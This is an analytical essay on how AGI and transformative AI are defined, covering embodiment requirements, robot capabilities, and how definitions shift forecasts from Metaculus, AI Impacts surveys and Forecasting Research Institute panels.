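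Goertzel found the Tong test "fairly reasonable", according to Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023), but only as a test of "human-capable AGI". A very capable intelligence of another kind might fail it, just as a system could do well on Legg and Hutter's formula without resembling a person. He added that no single test could be decisive, even for human-capable AGI. He had been less cautious in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), where he considered it relatively straightforward to tell when a machine had reached the human level, for example when a robot graduated from university, and thought that only partial progress was hard to measure.

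People who think AGI needs a body also disagree about whether a virtual one is enough. Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment includes virtual environments, but they ultimately require a robot because they believe no simulation has all the difficulties of the real world. *A call for embodied AI* (2024), which describes language models as only one component of a truly embodied agent, also allows the agent's environment to be "digital or physical". If a digital environment is enough, a system only has to act, see what happens and learn from it. A program that writes code, runs it and corrects its mistakes already does much of this. The claim that intelligence needs embodiment is far more plausible under this looser definition, but it is no longer a reason to build a robot.

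### What paralysis and language models show

Stephen Hawking could not have made a cup of coffee in the last decades of his life, but nobody would conclude that he had lost his general intelligence, so any test he would have failed for that reason measures something else. His case is direct evidence against including physical skill in the definition of intelligence. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a mind needs a body to develop, because Hawking had an ordinary childhood and learned about the world by moving around in it.

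Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, never walk unaided, but their intelligence is usually in the normal range. So walking, climbing and carrying things around can't be necessary for general intelligence. However, these children still see, hear, feel and usually use their hands a little, and their parents bring things to them. A language model trained only on text has none of this. The evidence from disability therefore shows that general intelligence doesn't require a normally working body, but it may still require a body of some kind.

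People who want physical skill in the definition have a good reply to the case of paralysis. In 2012, Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported that a woman had drunk coffee by herself using a robotic arm controlled through a sensor in her brain, almost 15 years after a stroke left her unable to move her limbs or speak. She lacked a working body, and she could use a substitute once she had one. By contrast, when engineers connect present AI systems to very good robots, the systems still can't do most of what a person would do with the same machines.

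To take account of this, the requirement could be that a general intelligence should be able to learn to use a suitable body if given one. Nothing suggests Hawking would have failed that requirement. Burnell and colleagues took a similar approach when they counted motor control as part of one mental faculty. Under this requirement, a fairer coffee test would first have a person make the coffee by operating the same robot from another room. If she succeeds and the AI fails, the fault is in the AI rather than the robot's hands.

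Language models are the main evidence against the claim that intelligence needs a body to develop. They learned from text and images that cups break and ice melts, and robots can act on some of this knowledge. Wang and Sun describe the two main ways of building robot software, both of which use models trained on language and pictures. In one, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and passes them to the robot as code or commands. In the other, a vision-language-action model takes in camera images and words and produces the movements itself. Google's RT-2, an early model of this second kind, used what it had learned about extinction from the web to pick up a toy dinosaur when someone asked for the extinct animal.

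Defenders of embodiment reply that such models have learned facts without understanding how things work. Peng and colleagues cite experiments from developmental psychology in which language models did worse than children, especially at reasoning about causes. They suggest that people learn about causes by trying things out. Tan and Jaiswal cite poor results on common sense. This evidence is about models from 2023 or earlier, and some of it is out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 nine points out of ten for general knowledge, which includes common sense.

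A better form of the reply is that words can't convey everything a body learns. A written description of riding a bicycle does not teach anyone to ride. Wang and Sun think present models fail at new kinds of physical task because the models have not learned physical laws well enough to predict the effects of their own movements. That is probably right, and it means a machine needs practice with a real or simulated body to become good at moving. But it doesn't show that a machine needs the same practice to prove theorems or advise a client on tax. The present evidence that physical skill depends on having a body is much clearer than the evidence that general reasoning does.

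The examples of paralysed people and language models don't weaken the practical case for a physical definition, which is that a system that cannot act physically cannot nurse a patient, wire a house or pick fruit. Tan and Jaiswal add that anyone who dismisses movement as "just robotics" could dismiss vision and language in the same way, until only abstract reasoning was left. Their argument has some force against definitions that include hearing and vision but leave out touch and movement. Movement clearly belongs in the definition if AGI is supposed to mean a machine that can replace human labour. If it means a machine that can think as well as people do, Hawking's case seems decisive against requiring movement, and the restated requirement is the most one can reasonably ask for.

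### Where robots stand

In May 2025, Wang and Sun placed the best robots between levels 1 and 2 of their scale. Many could do a single task reliably in unfamiliar surroundings. Helix, from the company Figure, could pick up many kinds of object and do various indoor tasks, sometimes with two robots working together. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, could work in homes that were not in its training data. But Wang and Sun judged that it had mainly learned to do similar tasks in new places, which is easier than doing new kinds of task. They compared level 1 to software that translates between one pair of languages and level 2 to software that translates between many, so by their analogy robots were several years behind chatbots.

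They identify some weaknesses that would matter in a stranger's kitchen. Most robot models processed an instruction completely before the robot began to act, so calling out "no, the other cupboard" halfway through a task might have had no effect. Most used only vision and text, so they could not detect the sound of a kettle boiling. A changed camera angle could cause errors. Models that control a robot in real time also have to be small to run fast enough, and π0.5 had fewer than 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading language models.

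Progress since then has not yet produced a generally useful humanoid robot. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an April report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) wrote that most humanoids still can't do much useful work, and that customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. They estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. They warn against trusting that trend, because it starts from a few hundred machines and the buyers are unusual. Most robots are much simpler. Factories made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, along with 570,000 robotic arms and 81,000 four-legged robots, which firms use for inspection and security.

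Even with perfect software, the supply of parts would keep the number of humanoid robots small. Their joints need reducers, which are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, one of the types a humanoid needs. Each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's estimate uses six, so manufacturers could build 500,000 a year if every planetary reducer went into humanoids.

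Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand became almost unlimited. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. They think manufacturers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Billions of people do physical work, and building a billion robots at 10 million a year would take a century, although output would presumably keep growing and robots might help build more robots.

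These limits matter for only some definitions. A single robot that could do any manual job would satisfy Nilsson's later wording, because the capability to automate the jobs would exist. But it would have almost no effect on employment until factories had made millions of copies. Software has no comparable delay, so an AI that could do desk work might spread within months of its invention, while one that could also do manual work would need years to reach most workplaces.

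### How far each test is from a pass

The coffee test is probably still well out of reach. In January 2024 Figure showed a humanoid making coffee by putting a pod into a machine and pressing a button, but the machine was on the counter in front of it. The test also requires the robot to enter an unfamiliar house, search the cupboards, work out how a new machine operates and follow a conversation at the same time. That would take something like level 3 on Wang and Sun's scale. Forecasts in this area have tended to be too early. Around 2010, when Willow Garage's PR2 was among the most capable robots, Foresight Institute's *AI* said it was doubtful that any existing robot could come close to passing, but predicted that robots would be usable in about a decade, around 2020, and skilful a decade after that.

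Axios' *This robot went to college* (2017) reports that in 2017 Bina48, a talking robot, completed a 16-week course in the philosophy of love at a Californian university alongside 31 other students. This was one course, not a degree, and its instructor had worked with the robot's developers to prepare the robot. Current language models could probably pass most of the written work for many degrees. The remaining obstacles are physical work, such as laboratory classes, and memory, since GPT-5 could not carry what it learned from one session to the next without outside notes. An online degree in a subject like history seems the closest of all these tests to being passed, but it is also the version of the university test that has least to do with a body.

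The employment test allows for partial success, and AI systems are much closer to doing the jobs of the paralegal and the programmer on Nilsson's list than that of the roofer's helper. Home health aide may be among the last jobs AI can do, because it combines lifting and washing with judgment and tact, a mistake can injure someone, and the person receiving care would have to accept a machine. If the humanoids of 2026 can do little useful work, AI can't yet pass on most of the manual jobs, and it must be well short of passing on the whole list even if it can do every desk job.

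The difficulty of the embodied Turing test depends on which animal a robot must match. Four-legged robots already walk well enough to patrol a building, but a squirrel also climbs, leaps between moving branches, finds food and avoids predators, all while using very little energy. Level 5 of Wang and Sun's scale, which requires human-level skill at open-ended tasks, is at least as far off as matching a squirrel. The Tong test could be easier than either, because software can practise in a simulated house millions of times without breaking anything. How close any system is to passing it depends on which tasks the testers draw and how many successes they require.

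## How the definition moves the forecast date

Forecasters sometimes give AGI a later date when the definition requires a working robot. Other parts of the definition can move the date just as far, and so can the wording of the survey question.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a single forecast, opened two questions about general AI in 2020. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, followed seven months later. Each lists four tests that a single system must pass. Manifold, a prediction market, has a copy of the harder question that reprints its criteria in full.

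| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | Easy for a typical college-educated person | Possible for at least some people |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on Winograd schemas | At least 75% in every subject of a large set of exam questions, and 90% on average |
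| Mathematics or programming | A 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | At least 90% of interview-level programming problems right at the first attempt |
| Game or robot | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people |

The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest that offered a silver medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation. In an adversarial Turing test, the organisers instruct the judges to ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The piano didn't fit through the doorway because it was too narrow." People see at once that "it" means the doorway, and that it would mean the piano if the last word were "wide".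 The exam questions and programming problems on the harder list come from datasets by Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues. Hendrycks later led the work on *A Definition of AGI*.

A confident and credible statement from the developers is enough to resolve either question, even without a public test. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice can decide by majority vote.

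An earlier version of the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, counted any system that passed the four tests as an AGI. It required the system to do the mathematics with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Metaculus has since dropped that limit, which made the tests slightly easier, and renamed the question, so a system that would once have counted as the first AGI will now count only as "weakly general".

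### The forecasts since 2020

The table gives the median forecast for each question at various times. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, recorded both medians for October 2022. The Decoder gives two figures from other dates for the easier question, and the rest come from Metaculus.

| When forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Source |
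|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

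In July 2023 forecasters expected weakly general AI in January 2026, but it had not arrived by the end of that month. From October 2025 to July 2026 the forecast date stayed roughly two years away, while AI models were improving quickly. By late October 2026 the forecast date was only ten months away.

The forecasts are spread widely around these medians. In October 2026, the middle half of the forecast for the harder question ran from March 2028 to October 2036. For the easier one, it ran from September 2026 to November 2029, so forecasters put about a quarter of their probability on dates that had already passed. A past date could still be correct because the official date will be the day somebody publicly described the successful system, even if the decision that it qualifies comes later.

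### How much of the gap is due to the robot

The two medians were 12 years apart in October 2022 and a little over three years apart in October 2026. This gap may reflect more than the extra time that forecasters think robotics needs, because the questions differ in every row of the first table. The harder question also requires a longer conversation with more hostile judges, and it covers expert knowledge and professional programming, while the easier one covers pronouns and school mathematics.

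A system also has to pass all four tests, so the date depends on whichever comes last. If forecasters expect a machine to build the model car before it can pass a two-hour Turing test with skilled judges, removing the car test would not change their date. That order is plausible because a machine could give itself away by answering questions on tax law, Finnish grammar and organic chemistry within a second, which few people can do, or by admitting that it is a machine, as developers usually train chatbots to do. The robot has to build the car only once and could satisfy the criterion even if it failed its next nine attempts, though people would want a household robot to be much more reliable.

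In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that used nearly the same list as the harder question but replaced the robot with Montezuma's Revenge. Hadshar reports that the median answer was 2060 among about 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future, and 2046 among about two dozen experts. When the tournament closed, Metaculus users expected the version with the robot in 2040, which was six years before the experts' date for the version without it and 20 years before the superforecasters' date.

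The choice of forecasters can matter more than whether the definition requires a robot. The groups consisted of different people, who forecast under different rules and discussed the question with different colleagues, so their forecasts don't show that removing the robot requirement delays AGI. Isolating the requirement's effect would mean asking the same people about two lists that are otherwise identical.

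### One old video game

According to Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, by February 2026 AI had met every requirement for "weakly general" status except the video game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires a single system, and these are three different models, though a newer model could presumably do all three. His claim about the Turing test is the most doubtful. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 post about this Turing test, describes it as the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only one in which somebody tries to make the machine fail.

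In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must climb down ladders, jump over a skull and reach a key before scoring any points, and usually dies many times on the way. A program that learns by repeating whatever earned points therefore has almost nothing to learn from at first.

When Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017) closed to predictions in August 2018, the estimate was June 2019, only ten months away. Later in 2018 OpenAI described a program that sometimes found all 24 rooms, but it had practised for far more than 100 hours and could not take an SAT. In November 2025 the estimate on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), a question about learning the game in under half an hour, was April 2026, about 18 months before the date then forecast for weakly general AI. Only 62 people had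 answered that question, so the comparison is rough. But if they were right, the main obstacles were building a single system that could do everything on the list and finding somebody willing to demonstrate it, rather than the game itself. AI companies have little commercial reason to spend money showing that their best models can play a game from 1984.

The list could therefore exclude a system that does useful work in hundreds of occupations, or admit one that is not general at all. Metaculus requires a "unified" system, which should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or name the objects in the game as it plays. This rules out four separate programs joined together, but a developer could still train one network on exactly these four tests. Such a network might pass them all and still be very bad at other tasks, such as planning a wedding.

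The defence of the list is that nobody seems to have built a system like that, and a model trained for many other purposes that also passed all four tests could probably do much else. That seems right, but it means that much of the evidence for generality comes from how developers trained the model, and the criteria barely mention training now that the limit on SAT exams is gone.

Winograd schemas are an example of a test that showed less than its designers hoped. The designers wanted questions that a system could answer only by understanding them, not by using statistics from large collections of text. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that statistical methods did far better on the schemas than anyone had anticipated.

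The harder question is open to the same objection. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the system that eventually satisfies the Metaculus question will be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that it won't be. The market was small, used play money and depended on one person's judgment, so the figure is weak evidence of the real probability. Still, people who forecast the date may not believe that the event they are forecasting is AGI.

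### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks AI researchers about everything that humans do instead of using a list of tests. In each of the four surveys it has run since 2016, it asks about two events that sound almost the same.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines high-level machine intelligence as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour arrives when this is true of all occupations. In both cases, respondents should ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and should "think feasibility, not adoption". Both definitions include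 physical work.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
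| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Not everyone answers every question. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for high-level machine intelligence and 774 for full automation of labour.

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see why it would take another 69 years for them to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues agree that reaching the task milestone seems either to imply reaching the occupation milestone or to mean that it is close, and say they do not know what explains the gap.

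Grace and colleagues mention some differences between the questions. Only the one about tasks began by telling respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons, and then about a job even harder to automate, will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" with no particular task in mind. This seems the most natural explanation, although they did not test it.

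The format of the question also affects the forecast. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, such as the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible. The other half received fixed dates, such as 20 years from now, and supplied the probabilities. In 2023, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away, although both groups were given the same definition.

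The respondents probably don't have a settled date in mind before the survey. Many seem to work out an answer on the spot, and it depends on what the question has just made them think about. A large sample does not solve this problem. As Grace and colleagues explain, the narrower margin of error in 2023 reflects more certainty about what the average respondent thinks, not agreement among respondents.

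The surveys may be a better guide to changes in opinion than to the date itself, because their questions change little between surveys. Both dates moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023, the year ChatGPT became famous. But between 2016 and 2022 they moved in opposite directions, with the date for all tasks moving one year earlier and the date for all occupations moving 28 years later.

News reports usually give only the earlier date, and AI Impacts has tended to do the same. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledged that its headline figure was biased because it left out the answers about full automation. Forecasts of early arrival depend less on the wording. In 2023 the average respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037, a difference of ten years rather than 69.

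AI Impacts collected the answers for the most recent survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and about 10% of the recipients replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. In this survey the gap had narrowed to 56 years, but the reason for it was still unclear.

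### Definitions that leave out the body

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey that asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do different shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of them. The median forecasts gave AI an even chance of being able to do 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. On these answers, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as going from 21.5% to 90%, so the forecast date could move by decades depending on whether a definition says "most", "90%" or "all".

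Vaguer wording does not always have this effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would collectively be able to do "almost all economically relevant tasks" by 2060. That is practically the same date as the 2016 survey found for every task. The phrase "almost all" should have led to an earlier date, but respondents may not have considered what it left out, whereas the difference between 90% and 99% is hard to miss.

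The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made an even sharper distinction. Their median date for a system that could pass the four tests was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, a larger group of them gave a median chance of only 13% that by 2070 there would be cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such systems would. They evidently did not think that a system able to pass the four tests would necessarily be able to do everyone's job.

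In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel about a definition of AGI that covers only non-physical work. To qualify, a commercially available AI system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. Running it would have to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The definition uses professionals' 2025 performance as the standard, so the standard will not rise if AI tools make them better at their jobs.

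The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Because the 2050 date assumes that agreement happens before 2100, combining the experts' medians gives only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (80% × 50%). Calculated this way, the chance would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

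Metaculus users, by contrast, expected a system with a robot in November 2030. The panel's definition does not require a robot, yet its forecast date is about 20 years later. The most likely reason is that the Metaculus list requires assembling one model car, holding one long conversation and answering two sets of test questions, while the panel's definition covers every desk job in the economy. An AI could be better than nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers and still not meet the panel's definition because it was a poor air traffic controller. It would also have to be as reliable as a professional at the 90th percentile, who gets the accounts right month after month, even when clients change their minds and records are missing.

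Some of the difference probably comes from who answered and what they had to predict. The panel forecast its own future agreement, which could come years after the technology. Its experts may also be too cautious. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with a success rate of 80%. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that could already do tasks of 3.1 hours. Differences between groups would also explain why the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 gave an earlier date, 2042, for machines that can do every task, including physical ones, even though that standard is, on paper, far harder than the panel's.

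A poll from October 2026 also left out physical work but set a much lower bar. Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks unlike those in its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and a further 43.7% expected one within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century. The poll was too small and informal to show how much of this difference is due to the definition, but robotics can't explain it because neither definition requires a body. "A wide range" of tasks is a much easier standard than 90% of the tasks in every occupation, and matching a well-trained person is easier than beating nine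 professionals out of ten.

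## Transformative AI, defined by its effect on the economy

Holden Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on AI's consequences, whereas terms such as AGI describe a machine by comparing it with people. Karnofsky was deciding at the time how much the foundation he led, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), should spend on the risks of advanced AI, and he wanted a name for the kind of AI that would matter most to the world.

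He chose those two revolutions because he thought they had permanently changed the nature of civilization, and both seemed to come largely from technologies and ideas that people had developed using their intelligence. AI might cause a third such change by doing a wide range of jobs better than people, or by speeding up research in one important field.

Karnofsky knew that "comparable to" left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. An AI system counts as transformative if it meets any one of three descriptions:

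- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of this size.
- It could do, without help and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, as a very advanced surveillance system or autonomous weapon might be.

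The test based on jobs and wages resembles the definition in OpenAI's charter, written two years later, but it specifies the share of work, the cost and the year. Both concern what a system can do. If an AI could do half the world's paid work but firms didn't use it, nothing like an industrial revolution would follow. Karnofsky accepted that neither of his definitions strictly implied the other, although he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite probably meet the simple one. So from the start, the term could mean either an effect on the world or the ability to produce it.

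### A tenfold rise in growth

It is also unclear what makes a change comparable to the industrial revolution. That period stands out because economic growth sped up after thousands of years of very slow growth, and then kept going. By common estimates, world output roughly tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so the age of computers would already have surpassed the industrial revolution if only the size of the increase mattered.

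Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people who came across its definition misunderstood it, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To show how large a change it meant, the organization charted six measures of human power and well-being over recorded history. These measures changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the scientific revolution or the two world wars.

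Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replaced the comparison with a growth rate in her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she described transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

If an economy grows by a fraction g each year, its doubling time in years is:

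$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 10 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 11 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | 706 times |

An economy growing at 3% a year expands about tenfold in 80 years, while one growing at 30% does so in under nine. China's economy grew at roughly 10% a year for about three decades after 1980, largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Cotra's definition requires the whole world economy to grow three times as fast, without a richer economy to adopt technology from.

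A growth rate is easier to check than a historical comparison, but defining transformative AI by growth excludes some of what Karnofsky meant to include. A government might use AI surveillance to make its rule permanent while its economy grew at 2% a year, and a war fought with AI weapons would probably shrink the economy. Either could change history as much as the steam engine did without meeting the definition.

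### Nuclear weapons, electricity and the industrial revolution

People also call AI "transformative" when they mean a far smaller change than Karnofsky did. In response, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone divided the term into three levels in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). At every level the change must be "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. For example, nobody could abolish electricity now without a catastrophic loss of life. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

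| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, usually with a widespread rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The same aspects, so much that measures of human progress change drastically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

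Irreversibility alone is a weak sign that a change is important, and breadth and extremity matter more. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's examples include the QWERTY keyboard, which nobody has managed to replace in nearly 140 years, but life would be much the same with a different layout.

The term "transformative AI" is still ambiguous despite their names for the levels. They use it for change on the scale of electricity, and use "radically transformative AI" for what Karnofsky and Cotra were describing. Two people could therefore agree that transformative AI will arrive by 2035 while one expects a change comparable to electricity and the other expects the world economy to double every two or three years.

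All three levels refer to AI with the potential to cause the change, because nobody can be certain of the effects in advance. People can therefore apply the label before any change has happened, but they are then making a prediction. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI at the time might already be narrowly transformative, for instance if governments used it widely for surveillance.

### The economists' threshold

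Economists adopted the term later and set a lower threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set it at growth in total factor productivity of at least three to five times the historical average. Their paper, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, lists nine problems for economists to work on, including growth, income distribution, safety and human well-being.

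RAND attributes growth in output per hour of work to a better-qualified workforce, more equipment for each worker, and total factor productivity. Total factor productivity accounts for whatever growth the first two leave unexplained. It rises when the same people find a way to produce more with the same equipment.

If the historical average is 1% a year, roughly the American figure, the threshold is 3% to 5%. Output would grow faster than that, because firms invest more when returns are higher. In the standard textbook model, with a third of income going to the owners of capital, output per worker would grow by about 4.5% to 7.5% a year and double every 10 to 16 years. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is at most a quarter of the growth rate in Cotra's definition.

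Some scenarios labeled extreme fall between the two thresholds. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an "extreme change" scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030, well beyond most economists' estimates. If that gain took four years, growth would average about 7% a year. The same gain would take 13 months at the pace Cotra describes.

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek do not always use their own threshold. They asked speakers at a 2025 conference to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", according to their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and means millions of systems at least as good as the world's best minds in nearly every mental field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. This assumption describes what AI can do and leaves the speakers to work out the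 effect on productivity. In 2026 the three economists helped organise a public statement that AI could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did, and much faster, according to Forbes (2026). A change that large is closer to Karnofsky's scale than to their own threshold.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is stricter about ability. It defines transformative AI as algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than people, so that they could replace all human labour if deployed. It gives predicted arrival dates from 2027 to 2047. The 2032 date comes from Metaculus forecasts of a system that passes four tests, and the 2047 date comes from the survey of AI researchers about machines that can do every task. The two groups were predicting different events, and neither was predicting a growth rate.

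### AGI without transformation, and transformation without AGI

Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy wanted its definition to avoid arguments about whether AI would be a single program, have feelings or be able to love. Researchers who disagree about whether software can be conscious can still forecast the same economic change, such as the economy starting to double every two or three years.

The definition avoids the dispute about bodies in the same way, because it does not require a robot or rule one out. Software alone is enough if it can raise growth tenfold. But if growth on that scale needs machines that can lay bricks and nurse patients, transformative AI will not arrive until those machines do. Researchers can settle which is true by studying the economy, without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

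A system could be transformative without being AGI. One of Karnofsky's examples is an AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. It might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did and still be unable to teach a class or tell when a customer is joking. Its poor social cognition would then be enough for it to fail DeepMind's test of ten mental faculties. Cotra likewise thought a transformative system could have gaps and be somewhat less capable overall than a person.

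AGI could also exist without transforming the economy. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that equals a well-educated adult in every mental ability, but the computing power for each copy costs $5 million a year. The system would meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, but almost nobody would employ it. It would fail Karnofsky's test based on jobs, which includes a limit on cost. A society might also deliberately slow the adoption of a cheaper system. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that gradual adoption of a transformative technology can be the best policy when its harms are uncertain.

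Karnofsky thought that anything that qualified as AGI would probably be transformative too, so he expected the two concepts to differ mainly in cases where AI was transformative without being AGI. But if Chen, Belkin and colleagues are right that current language models are AGI, the world already has AGI that has not been transformative. *The Economics of p(doom)* mentions their claim and notes that the transformative effects on the economy are still to come.

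### Recognising it in time

Nobody can confirm that a definition based on growth has been met until the growth has happened. One year of very fast growth would prove little, since economies also grow fast when they recover from a slump. Statisticians would need several years of data, and by then the economy might already have doubled.

The change might also become unavoidable long before it shows up in growth statistics. Open Philanthropy suggests that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had yet to happen. If AI follows the same course, a government that waits for the statistics will act too late to influence the outcome.

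Even accurate growth figures would not show that AI caused the growth. EIG's *Understanding AI and productivity* reports that productivity in the United States has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. AI may have contributed, but the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small compared with the economy, and after a pandemic during which unusually many people changed jobs and started businesses. GDP can also miss some of AI's economic effects. Agrawal and colleagues describe research by Coyle and Poquiz, who found that GDP leaves out much of the value of free digital goods and of improvements in personalised services.

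Forecasters can reply that they don't need to wait for growth if they can measure something that comes before it. Cotra used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In her report, she asks when a developer will be able to afford enough compute to train a transformative model, meaning one that would cause the transition if many copies ran everywhere. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* sets out her method in two steps.

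The first step is to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some finite amount is enough and made six estimates of that amount. The lowest, about 10²⁸ FLOP, starts from the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, counts everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved. For comparison, Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2022.

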